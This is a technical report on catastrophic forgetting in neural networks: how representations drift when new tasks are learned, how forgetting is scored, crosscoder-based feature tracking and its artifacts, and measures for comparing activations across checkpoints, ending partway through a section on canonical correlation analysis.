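# The stability-plasticity dilemma in neural networks: how representations drift when new tasks are learned, and how the drift is measured

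## The dilemma, and how learning in sequence is set up and scored

The stability-plasticity dilemma is the difficulty of building a system that learns new things quickly without forgetting old ones just as quickly. Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of the brain, named the problem in 1980. In an essay for Neuronline, a Society for Neuroscience website, he asked, "Why does a fast-learning rate not force a fast-forgetting rate?" His *Adaptive resonance theory* (2013) gives the example of a person who learns a new friend's face without suddenly forgetting the faces of family.

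There is good reason to expect that it would. A fast learner has to change a lot for each new item, and if old knowledge sits in the parts that change, the old knowledge suffers. Smaller changes protect it, at the price of a slow learner. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, described both ways of failing. A pattern recognizer can be rigid, and unable to form a category for anything unfamiliar, or it can be unstable, and forever recode the categories it already had. Their remedy was an extra subsystem that detects unfamiliar input and sets off the search for a new category. (Stability is not always worth having. Grossberg's own exception is movement: the settings that steered an infant's arm would only get in the way of an adult's.)

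Artificial neural networks have the problem in an acute form, and the reason lies in where they keep what they learn.

### Weights, representations and readouts

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. A photograph's representation in a layer is the vector of activations it produces there. In the classic image networks, early layers respond to simple features and later layers to patterns that mean more to a human viewer (Pelosin, *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis*, 2022). A last set of weights, the readout, turns the final representation into an answer, usually one score for each possible class. Some networks have a separate readout for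 each task, each called a head.

Training usually starts from random weights. The network produces an answer for each example in a batch, a formula called the loss measures the error, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats with new batches for thousands of steps.

The loss counts only the examples in the batch, so once the old examples are gone, a step that ruins the network's answers to them does not raise the loss. Almost any step can change those answers, because all the tasks share one set of weights. Interference is the effect that training on one task has on another through shared weights, and it can help as well as harm. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traced the harm to the same shared weights that make such networks useful. They let a network generalize and cope with degraded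 input, but they also leave everything it has learned open to change by later training.

### Early networks and sums

Researchers in the 1980s knew that learning a new task would interfere with old ones, but they mostly expected the effect to be mild. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues supposed that the many small weight changes made for a new task would largely cancel out in their effect on old tasks. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) compares this guess with the results of later tests.

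In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 "ones" sums (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it got all of them right, and then trained it on the 17 "twos" sums alone. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by 15. Even 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which belong to both sets, went badly wrong in the first trials. Adding neurons, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the weights did not reduce the forgetting to a tolerable level.

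People forget too, but more gradually than networks do. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", say) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of the same exercise, it had lost nearly all the old pairs by the point at which people still recalled half. This severe loss is why the effect is called catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting.

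Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in a family of memory models. As the models learned more, their ability to tell studied items from new ones either fell or fluctuated instead of improving steadily, as one would hope.

These early tests were strict, counting a pattern as forgotten if any of the network's output neurons landed too far from the original target. Hetherington and Seidenberg tried a gentler measure from nineteenth-century memory research, which is how quickly the network relearns the old material. Networks often relearned it very quickly, even after failing every item. French adds that later work found cases where the loss went deeper. We therefore can't tell from a score of zero on the old task alone whether the knowledge is gone or whether most of it remains but no longer reaches the output in usable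 form.

### The standard experiment

Modern experiments follow the same plan as the one with sums. Researchers train a network on task 1, save a copy of it (a checkpoint), continue training on task 2 without access to the task 1 data, save another checkpoint, and test on new examples of both tasks. A task is a set of inputs and their desired outputs, learned in one stage of training. Most researchers make tasks by splitting an existing dataset. Split MNIST, a popular toy example, divides a collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, which the network learns in sequence. Real-world data rarely change so abruptly, and some researchers study gradual transitions instead, but sharp boundaries make it easy to tell which stage of training caused a loss in performance.

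Sequential training is usually compared with training a network of the same design on all the tasks mixed together. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, trained networks on Split MNIST both ways for the same total number of steps. Mixed training scored 98% or better every time. The network therefore has enough capacity to learn all ten digits, and the order of the data is what hurts its performance in sequential training.

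How much it hurts depends on what the test demands, and here the literature distinguishes three settings.

In task-incremental learning, the network is always told which task an input belongs to, just as someone who learns the piano and then the violin always knows which one they are playing. In domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same but the circumstances change, as when a driver who learned in sunshine meets snow, and the network is not told the circumstances at test time. In class-incremental learning, the list of possible answers grows. After a stage on cats and dogs and another on cows and horses, the network must also tell a cat from a cow. Split MNIST can be set up in all three ways.

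| Setting | Question at test time in Split MNIST | Accuracy, pairs in sequence | Accuracy, pairs mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which of these two digits is it? (pair given) | 84% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is it the first or the second digit of its pair? (pair not given) | 60% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is it? | 20% | 98.2% |

The last two rows are close to what a network would score if it remembered only the final pair. In the domain-incremental test, a network that was perfect on the final pair and guessed at random on the other four would average 60%. In the class-incremental test, a network that was perfect on the final pair but labeled every earlier image with one of that pair's digits would average 20%. The averages do not prove that the networks behaved this way, but they suggest that the networks retained very little of the earlier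 pairs.

The task-incremental figure is milder partly because each pair has its own head, which later training doesn't change, so any forgetting comes from changes in the shared layers underneath. The task label also helps a lot. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, point out that if each task held a single class, the label would be the answer. Forgetting is also easy to avoid altogether in this setting. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias trained a small separate network for each pair and scored 99.6%. The reason to share one network is that learning one task might help with another, which separate networks rule out.

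Class-incremental scores need a different caution, because errors can come from forgetting or from distinctions the network never learned. If 1 and 2 belong to different pairs, the network never trains on them together, so it could confuse them even if it kept every earlier skill.

Many methods try to reduce forgetting, and three come up often. Replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into training on the new one. Weight anchoring, or parameter regularization, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most to old tasks. Output distillation, a kind of functional regularization, penalizes differences between the network's outputs and those of an earlier checkpoint on a chosen set of inputs.

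### Keeping score

The usual way to record results on more than two tasks is a table that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) set out in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They test the network on every task after each stage of training. The entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to i, so each row gives the results at one checkpoint and each column shows the accuracy on one task over the course of training.

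A network trained on two tasks in sequence might score 95% on task 1 after the first stage, then 60% on task 1 and 90% on task 2 after the second.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint after task 1 | 95% | not yet trained |
| Checkpoint after task 2 | 60% | 90% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, here 75%. Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal: for each earlier task j, take the final accuracy R(T, j), where T is the number of tasks, subtract R(j, j), the accuracy right after learning that task, and average the differences. Here it is 60 minus 95, or −35 points. Forgetting turns the sign round, so this network has forgotten 35 points of task 1. (The empty cell matters only for forward transfer, which compares the score on a task before any training on it with that of an untrained network.)

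Backward transfer and forgetting can disagree over longer sequences of tasks. Backward transfer compares the network's final accuracy on an old task with its accuracy just after learning that task, while Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from the best accuracy the network ever had on it. They give the example of a network that scores 70% on a task at first, 80% after learning a second task, then 60%, then 50%. Backward transfer is −20 points, but forgetting is 30 points because it also counts the loss of the 10 points gained from the second task.

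Average accuracy doesn't show whether a network forgot the old task or failed to learn the new one. Suppose another network's weights barely change after task 1, so it keeps its 95% on that task but reaches only 55% on task 2. Its average is also 75%, though it has forgotten nothing. Chaudhry and colleagues measure this lack of plasticity as intransigence, which is the accuracy a reference network reaches on the new task when trained on all the data together, minus the accuracy the sequential network reaches. If the reference network scored 92%, intransigence would be 2 points for the plastic network and 37 for the rigid one.

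Lopez-Paz and Ranzato observed both sides of the trade-off in an experiment with 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a fixed angle. They trained a plain network on the tasks in order and varied the number of passes through each task's data. With one pass, final average accuracy was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With two passes they were 49% and −25, and with five they were 43% and −40. These figures imply that average accuracy on a task just after the network had learned it was roughly 61%, 73% and 81%, respectively. Longer training therefore improved accuracy on the current task but lowered final accuracy, because the network forgot much more afterwards. When the data from all tasks was shuffled together, the same extra passes raised final accuracy from 83% to 89%.

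### Two meanings of "drift"

The scores measure the network's outputs, but its internal activations also change. This change is commonly called "drift", a term with two meanings.

Neuroscientists use "representational drift" to describe an unexpected finding that individual neurons in an animal gradually change their responses to the same place or smell over days or weeks, while the animal's behavior stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to artificial networks. It defines drift as a change in a task's representations that accumulates over time without a change in performance on that task, which excludes fluctuations that settle back. If performance also changes, the paper calls this learning or forgetting, so the changes in representations during catastrophic forgetting do not count as drift.

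In neuroscience, drift means that representations change while behaviour holds steady, which is the surprising part. That definition is awkward for comparing checkpoints of a network, because the comparison shows only that the activations have changed, and finding out whether performance also changed takes a separate test. In this report, drift means any lasting change in the representations of the same inputs as training continues, and we state in each case whether performance held. For example, a network whose activations for task 1 have shifted while its score fell from 95% to 60% has drifted in this wider sense only. It would have drifted in both senses if the score had stayed at 95%.

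## How training on a new task changes the response to old inputs

Training on a new task can change a network's answer to an old input in two ways. The readout can change, so the same representation produces a different answer. The layers below it can also change, so the old input produces a different representation. Ordinary training changes both at once, but the effect is easier to follow if the lower layers are kept fixed.

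### When only the readout moves

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, worked out this simple case and called it the frozen-feature model. The network learns the first task in the ordinary way. During the second task only the readout learns, and everything below it stays frozen. (They had a reason to start here, having found that the layers nearest the output change most in sequential training.)

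With the lower layers frozen, each input x produces a fixed list of numbers in the last layer before the readout. Ramasesh and colleagues call these numbers features. The output is a weighted sum of them, and the readout supplies the weights. One step of gradient descent on the new task changes the output for an old input x by

Δf(x) = −η · Σ Θ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′)

where the sum runs over the new task's training examples x′. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The last factor is the error gradient, which for a squared loss is simply the output minus the target. Θ(x, x′) is the feature overlap between the old input and the new one: multiply their features pairwise and add up the products.

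The formula holds because each new example shifts the readout weights in proportion to its own features, by an amount that depends on its error, and that shift changes the old output only through the old input's features.

For example, a network with two features might have a readout of (1, 0) and give an old input with features (1, 0) the correct output, 1. A new input with features (0.6, 0.8) should produce −1 but produces 0.6, an error of 1.6. The smallest change to the readout that fixes this error subtracts 1.6 times the new input's features, which leaves the readout at (0.04, −1.28). The new output is now 0.04 × 0.6 − 1.28 × 0.8 = −1, but the old output has fallen from 1 to 0.04. This drop of 0.96 equals the overlap between the two inputs' features, 0.6, times the error, 1.6.

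If the new input's features had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero. The readout would have moved to (1, −1) and the old output would have stayed at 1.

The two inputs in the first version don't conflict. A readout of (1, −2) gives the right answers, 1 for the old input and −1 for the new one, and training on both together would find a readout that gets both right. Training on the new input alone moves to the nearest readout that gets the new input right, which in this case gets the old input wrong.

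Ramasesh and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage:

|Δf(x)| ≤ η · ‖Θ(x)‖ · ‖∂L/∂f‖

Here ‖Θ(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps between x and the new examples, and the last factor is calculated the same way from the errors. If all the overlaps are zero, the output for x cannot change, so forgetting in this model requires some overlap.

Overlap alone is not enough to cause forgetting. If the second task repeats the first task's data, the overlap is about as large as it can be, but the errors are already small and nothing is forgotten. Weight updates from different examples can also cancel. Suppose the new task has a second input with features (0.6, −0.8) and an error of −1.6. Its effect on the first readout weight exactly cancels that of the other new input, so the old output stays at 1, though the bound would allow it to change by 1.92. Hinton and colleagues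 hoped for this kind of cancellation in 1986, but McCloskey and Cohen's network had far too little of it.

To test the role of overlap, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from planes and then cats from horses. They rotated the frozen features of the cat and horse images to reduce their overlap with the vehicle features. Large rotations reduced forgetting, and when the two sets of features were at right angles, the network's answers on cars and planes held steady throughout the second task. The readout weights still moved far from their old values, so the distance weights move is a poor guide to how much a network has forgotten.

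Forgetting in the frozen-feature model doesn't change the representation. The old input still has features (1, 0), so a new readout would restore the right answer. In a real network, the features change too, so a new readout may not restore it.

### Features as directions

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe what happens when they do. They borrow their tools from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which computations a trained network carries out internally, and there the word "feature" has a different meaning. A feature is a pattern that a layer has learned to detect, such as the color yellow or a curved edge, and the layer encodes it as a direction in the space of its activations. Each feature i has a feature vector φᵢ, whose length is the strength of the encoding. The layer's activation for input x is the sum of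 these vectors, each multiplied by how strongly the pattern is present in x:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …

This is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. It has a good deal of evidence behind it and some known exceptions. (Language models seem to need more than one dimension for the days of the week.)

A layer can hold more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. The vectors that represent the features then can't all be at right angles, but their overlap does limited harm if only a few features are active at a time.

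Training can rotate a feature vector or scale it, which means changing its length. Masip and colleagues ask what either change does to the feature's allocated capacity, a measure of how far the feature has its direction to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

The sum includes the feature itself, so the capacity is 1 when a feature is at right angles to all the others and falls toward 0 as they overlap with it more. Two features at (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a capacity of 1. If the second rotates to (0.6, 0.8), the overlap lowers both capacities to 0.74. If the first then shrinks to (0.5, 0), its capacity drops to 0.41, while its neighbor's rises to 0.92. This shrinking, called fading, reduces a feature's capacity only if the feature already overlaps with another. If the two features had stayed at right angles, the first would have kept a capacity of 1 after losing half its length. A feature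 can also lose capacity without changing, when an overlapping neighbor gets longer.

Readout misalignment is a separate kind of damage from lost capacity. Suppose a feature with no neighbors rotates from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Its capacity is still 1, but a readout of (1, 0) now returns 0 for it instead of 1. A new readout of (0, 1) would return 1 again. If the feature had shrunk to half its length without rotating, the old readout would return 0.5, and doubling the readout would fix that. Misalignment is therefore repairable in principle, but Masip and colleagues argue that lost capacity is not, because later layers receive only the layer's activation, in which the features are already mixed together.

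However, a feature with reduced capacity can still be perfectly readable. The overlapping features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) each have a capacity of 0.74, yet a readout of (1, −0.75) recovers the first perfectly, since it returns 1 for the first vector and 0 for the second. Overlap makes a feature unrecoverable only when there are too many others for any readout to cancel them all, which usually means more features than neurons. Fading does so only when the feature's length reaches zero or becomes so small that interference from its neighbors hides it. Capacity measures crowding, so checking whether the information is still readable takes a separate test.

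### What pushes a feature around

To find out when these changes happen, Masip and colleagues analyze a small model in which the features are known in advance. A readout w (they call it a probe) turns the activation into an output. When a second task begins it gets a new readout, and gradient descent on a squared loss then adjusts both the new readout and the feature vectors. On average, one step moves feature i by

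Δφᵢ = −η · (Σⱼ γⱼSᵢⱼ − βᵢ) · w

where γⱼ = w·φⱼ is how strongly the new readout relies on feature j, Sᵢⱼ is how strongly features i and j are active together on the new task's inputs, and βᵢ, the feature's contribution, is the average of its activation times the target. The expression in brackets is simpler than it looks. It equals the average, over the new examples, of the error times the activation of feature i. A feature moves, in other words, to the extent that it is active while the network is making mistakes on the new task, and it moves along the direction of the new readout. The readout follows a matching rule and moves along the directions of the active features.

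Suppose a feature learned on an old task is the vector (1, 0) and the old task's head is also (1, 0), so the head returns 1 for an old input that activates the feature at strength 1. The new task's head is (0.6, 0.8). A new input also activates the feature at strength 1 and has a target output of −1, but the new head returns 0.6. The error is 1.6, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the feature to (0.52, −0.64), rotating it by about 51 degrees and shortening it by 18%. The old head is unchanged, but it now returns 0.52 for the old input.

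The drop of 0.48 is the learning rate times the error times 0.6, the overlap between the two heads. Ramasesh and colleagues found the same dependence in a second version of their model, with a separate head for each task and a trainable layer below the heads. There, the change in an old output depends on the feature overlap multiplied by the similarity of the heads. A separate head therefore protects an old task from changes in the shared layers only to the extent that the new head points in a different direction from the old one.

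A new head usually starts out random, so its early errors are large. Ramasesh and colleagues trained the new head alone for up to five passes through the data before letting the rest of the network learn. This reduced forgetting in three kinds of image network, which still learned the new task about as well as before. The researchers attribute the extra forgetting without this step to the untrained head and the rest of the network adapting to each other. Masip's formula also suggests that training the head first reduces forgetting, because the features don't change while the errors are largest.

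In the formula's best case, the new task never activates the old task's features, so their vectors don't change. But weight decay, a common training setting, pulls all the weights slightly toward zero at every step, so unused features still slowly fade.

The worst case in the analysis is a pair of tasks that use the same features in opposite ways, so that a feature that counted toward "yes" in the old task must count toward "no" in the new one. Because the features are active and the errors are large, training makes large weight updates. A feature can also be active in the new task without being useful for it. Training on the new task then does nothing to keep that feature distinct from the others, and the network may lose it.

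All this assumes separate heads. If all the classes share one set of readouts, as in class-incremental learning, training also pushes shared features away from the old readouts. Images from the new task are never examples of the old classes, so training drives the old classes' scores on them toward zero. With the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, this push depends on how much probability the network gives the old classes, so most of it disappears once the network is confident that a new image is not one of them.

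### Toy networks

Masip and colleagues then trained such a model on five tasks in a row, each with five readouts. The model encoded 80 features in 20 neurons, so the features had to overlap. Each feature was absent from about 90% of inputs. In one version, the tasks had no features in common. In the other, every feature was active in every task, but each task's targets depended only on its own subset of features.

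The version with shared features forgot much more, and its old features lost capacity through both overlap and fading. The old readouts also received more signal than before from features unrelated to their task.

When features were shared, using more readouts per task worsened both forgetting and the loss of capacity. A geometric reason is that each readout changes features only along its own direction, so one readout leaves the other 19 directions unchanged, while five may leave only 15 unchanged.

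Making the encoder deeper did more damage. Masip and colleagues added linear layers to it, so the deeper network could compute nothing that the shallow one couldn't. The shared features lost nearly all their capacity. Tasks with separate features were also partly forgotten, even though their features lost little capacity and grew longer. The old readouts had been trained on shorter vectors, and it seems they no longer decoded the longer ones correctly.

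The paper conjectures that depth has this effect because all the layers must change in step to keep a feature's direction, whereas any single layer can shrink the feature. The best case also fails in a deep network for a simpler reason. With one layer, each feature has its own weights, which don't change when the feature is inactive. In a deeper network, all the features pass through the same later layers, so training those layers for one feature moves the others too. Practical networks are deep, so separate features protect them less than the one-layer formula implies.

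In further experiments, Masip and colleagues varied how the tasks used their shared features and measured forgetting as the fraction of the original performance lost. When the tasks shared all their features, forgetting was 0.36 if the old features were useless for the new task, 0.33 if the new task used them in the opposite way, and 0.21 if both tasks used them in the same way. Forgetting was thus slightly worse with useless features, which the analysis had covered only in a side remark, than with opposite use, the supposed worst case.

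Almost all of the 0.21 forgetting came from misalignment between the features and the old readout. Although the second task used the same features in the same way, it lengthened them, so the old readout overshot. A linear probe, a new linear readout trained on the same activations, showed almost no forgetting.

When the tasks used the features in opposite ways, the newly trained readout lost 0.16 of its accuracy, even though the features had gained length and capacity. Masip and colleagues think that the new task had packed the features into a different arrangement. In a crowded layer, a readout works partly because interference from some features cancels interference from others, and a new arrangement can permanently disrupt this cancellation. Misalignment therefore cannot always be repaired, and old information may not be readable even when capacity rises.

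Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result about crowding in an independent toy study, *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*. They generated data from 50 known features and trained a network on them in stages, with a bottleneck of nine neurons in one version and five in another. They tracked each feature's length and its overlap with the others, and fitted an equation for how the length changed over time. The features that lost the most length were both weak and heavily overlapped, especially soon after the network was first trained on them. Strong features were well preserved even in crowded directions. The capacity formula predicts this, since in the example above an overlapping feature's capacity fell from 0.74 to 0.41 when it lost half its length.

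Wasilewski and colleagues used replay throughout, and their tasks shared no features, so their results provide no evidence about the conflicts that worried Masip and colleagues. They also measured feature length, not accuracy on old tasks.

### Following features through a real network

Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder to find the features of a real network, which aren't known in advance as they are in a toy model. This is a small additional network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature.

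Fitting a separate sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint doesn't work well for tracking change. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how language models' readouts develop in training, cites evidence that dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn partly different features, so feature 12 at one checkpoint may have no counterpart at the next, or several counterparts.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) introduced the crosscoder. It reads the activations that one input produces in several networks, or in several checkpoints of one network, and compresses them into a single shared list of feature activations. It then rebuilds the activations of each network or checkpoint from that list, using a separate set of directions (a decoder) for each. A feature counts as the same across checkpoints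 if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. For example, if a feature's decoder vector is (1, 0) at one checkpoint, a vector of (0.5, 0) at the next means the feature has faded, and (0, 1) means it has rotated.

Language-model researchers have applied crosscoders to checkpoints from a single long training run, as in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) fitted crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time and found that detectors for particular words faded while detectors for grammatical categories emerged. Some of this change continued after accuracy had levelled off, so it counts as drift even in the neuroscientists' strict sense.

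Masip and colleagues applied the method to continual learning. They trained a small vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them together, on Split CIFAR-10, which divides 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes into five tasks of two classes each. The tasks were dog and truck, cat and automobile, horse and bird, frog and deer, then airplane and ship. Each task had its own head. After the last task, they fitted a crosscoder to the checkpoints and followed the five features that had mattered most to each task. They repeated the procedure with four random seeds.

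Accuracy on each task fell as the network learned later tasks. Overlap among the important features barely changed, so the drop was probably not caused mainly by features rotating toward one another. Feature lengths showed a clearer pattern, growing while the network learned the task the features served and shrinking as it learned later ones. One exception was that the first task's features grew after the second task. The two tasks involved similar classes (cats and cars, dogs and trucks) and used their features in similar ways.

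The important features also stayed active throughout, but their usefulness varied considerably between tasks. Several of the first task's features seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass. Asphalt helps somewhat to tell a truck from a dog. It is not much help with frogs and deer, but it still appears in the images. These features are close to the uninformative case, which did worst in the toy experiments.

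Fading and misalignment would both lower the old head's score, so Masip and colleagues tried to repair only the misalignment. For each old task, they built a new head from the feature vectors as they were after later training, weighting each vector by its importance when the network first learned the task. If the features had only moved, this head should have restored performance. It did for the first task, which shared features with the second, but gave only marginal gains on the others. They conclude that fading was the main cause.

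The conclusion is plausible, but the test is indirect. A readout head built by a fixed recipe may miss information that a trained head would pick up, and the recipe depends on the crosscoder having found the right directions. Larger readout weights can also compensate for a feature that has only faded, unless it has become so weak that other features obscure it.

Capacity and feature lengths rose in two earlier layers with successive tasks, which is unexpected because Ramasesh and colleagues had found earlier layers largely stable. In one case, a feature for flat surfaces, such as a floor, faded from the last layer after the first task, but a similar feature in a middle layer was important for the fifth. Earlier layers may retain some of what a late layer loses.

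Fading was less dominant when Masip and colleagues repeated the experiment as class-incremental learning, where the tasks share a readout. Feature lengths fell less sharply, and overlap became more of a problem. The main mechanism therefore seems to depend on the setting, even within one small network and one dataset. Masip and colleagues call the results preliminary. They warn that crosscoder features are approximations and that they have not tested how much the findings depend on the particular crosscoder.

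### How far to trust the crosscoder

The finding on fading may partly reflect the method used to measure it. A crosscoder has to explain each activation with few features, and the standard way to enforce this is to add a loss penalty proportional to each feature's activation and to the total length of its decoder vectors. Masip and colleagues' crosscoder kept only the six strongest features for each input, but it also had a small penalty of this kind. This penalty favors shorter decoder vectors, and the length of those vectors was used to measure fading.

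In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with a version trained further as a chat assistant. A crosscoder with the length penalty found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat version, because their decoder vectors for the original model had shrunk to almost nothing. Most of these features were not actually specific to the chat version.

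Two errors can make a crosscoder misrepresent a concept that both models share. In complete shrinkage, a feature is present in both models but weaker in one, and the crosscoder's sparsity penalty can push the feature's vector in that model to zero. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses one dictionary entry for a concept in one model and a different combination of entries in the other, so the shared concept looks like two separate ones.

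The test for both errors takes a feature's direction in the chat model, rescales it suitably, and measures how well it explains the original model's activations. A feature truly missing from the original model should explain almost nothing. The errors nearly disappeared in another crosscoder, which was trained without a length penalty and keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs.

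The same doubt hangs over the first crosscoder results. Lindsey and colleagues had compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the model it was fine-tuned from, using a dictionary of a million features and a length penalty. They found between four and five thousand features exclusive to each version, in clearly separate clusters. Minder and colleagues found that such clusters can be a product of the penalty. (Most of the shared features in Lindsey and colleagues' comparison pointed in nearly the same direction in both versions. For a few thousand, the directions had little in common or were even opposed.)

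The crosscoder may therefore exaggerate fading in the vision transformer. When a feature matters less to a later checkpoint, the penalty pushes the crosscoder to shrink the feature's vector more than the network did. The penalty can't explain all of the fading, because some features grew despite it and the class-incremental run showed less fading. A crosscoder without the penalty, together with Minder and colleagues' rescaling test, would better show how much of the fading is real. *Learning to Read Out*, which tracks features in the readout weights themselves, omits the penalty and leaves the decoder lengths unconstrained.

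A crosscoder is also better at finding what checkpoints share than what sets them apart. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature reduces the error for two models at once, so shared features take priority when the dictionary is too small to hold everything. Features exclusive to one model then have to cover several unrelated things to be included, and in Anthropic's models they were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) confirmed the bias in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, using artificial data where the true features were known, and found that crosscoders learned exclusive features later than shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for exclusive features recovered more of them but usually produced more false positives.

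Small changes are especially easy to miss. In language models fine-tuned on narrow material, a slight change in the activations can have a large effect on behavior. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, found that standard crosscoders missed the features responsible for such effects. Their own version, which adds a loss term for the difference between the activations before and after fine-tuning, found them. Masip and colleagues' dictionary had 192 entries for five checkpoints of a 128-neuron layer, which leaves little space for features that only one task needed.

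Another problem is that a crosscoder identifies a feature by the inputs that activate it, and new training may change those inputs. In a simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, features that were active on different inputs in two models showed up as features exclusive to one model or the other. A repurposed feature could therefore look like one feature fading and another growing. Minder and colleagues' version without the length penalty can't tell these cases apart either.

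Finally, the dictionary leaves part of each activation unexplained, and that part can affect the network's output. Minder and colleagues transplanted pieces of the chat model's activations into the original model's and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's. Over full responses, the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct brought the output slightly closer than all its features together did, though over the first few words the features did far better. A change in the unexplained part would affect the network's output without changing the length or direction of any feature.

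## Comparing activations from two checkpoints

A crosscoder is itself a trained model, so its errors get mixed up with the drift it is supposed to measure. Most studies use a simpler method, applying a formula to the raw activations from two checkpoints to get a single number. This needs no extra training, but the choice of formula matters a great deal because each one leaves out some kinds of change by design and others by accident.

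### The procedure

Researchers first choose a probe set, a fixed set of old-task inputs, preferably ones the network never trained on. They run it through every checkpoint and record the activations of one layer. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on 20 tasks of five object classes each. They saved a checkpoint after every task and ran the same held-out task 1 images through all 20 checkpoints.

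Each checkpoint then yields a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron. A similarity measure turns the tables from two checkpoints, X and Y, into one score, and scoring every pair of checkpoints gives a 20-by-20 grid. Averaging the scores for pairs one task apart, then two apart, and so on shows how drift builds up over the sequence.

Batch normalization, which many image networks use, can distort the comparison because it rescales activations with stored running averages that shift with each new task's data. Si and Qin replaced it with a method that normalizes each image separately, so that the stored averages couldn't contribute to the drift they measured. In recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps, researchers must also choose what to count as the representation. Si and Qin computed four versions: the activity of all neurons at one moment,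 each neuron's average over the trial, each neuron's time course, and the entire trajectory as one long vector.

To compare the measures on a small example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and three probe inputs produce the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) at the first checkpoint. These points form a triangle when plotted. Each neuron's activations already average zero, so we can skip subtracting each neuron's mean, which is the first step in most measures.

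### Comparing each input with itself

The most direct measure is the cosine similarity between an input's old and new activation vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers average it over the probe set. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each vector's mean across neurons.

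Cosine does not change when a vector gets longer or shorter, but it does change with nearly everything else, including a rotation of the whole layer. If we rotate the example by 90 degrees, the activations become (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1), and the cosine is 0 for every input. The triangle keeps its shape, so this is pure readout misalignment. An old readout with weights of (1, 0) returned 1, 0 and −1 before the rotation and now returns 0, −1 and 1, which is wrong for all three inputs.

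Cosine similarity can also fall when the readout's output is unchanged. If training added 5 to the second neuron's activation for every input, the three cosines would be 0.20, 1 and −0.51, but the same readout would still return 1, 0 and −1 because it gives that neuron no weight.

### Allowing for rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes distance (named after the bandit of Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit the bed) first removes any rotation. It finds the rotation or reflection R that brings X as close as possible to Y, and then measures what separates them:

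d(X, Y) = min over R of ‖Y − XR‖²_F = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The nuclear norm, ‖·‖_*, is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches space along its main directions. Researchers usually scale X and Y to a Frobenius norm of 1 first, so that the distance ranges from 0 to 2 and doesn't depend on their overall size.

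The rotated triangle is now at distance 0. Reordering the neurons also gives 0, because a reordering is a rotation or reflection. If we instead set the second neuron's activations to 0, leaving (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, 0), the distance is 0.42. The measure therefore detects the lost dimension, but it cannot detect when a pure rotation has misaligned the activations with the readout.

### Allowing for any linear map

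Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is even more permissive. It finds a weighted sum of the neurons at each checkpoint such that the two sums are as strongly correlated as possible over the probe set. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until no dimensions remain. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares.

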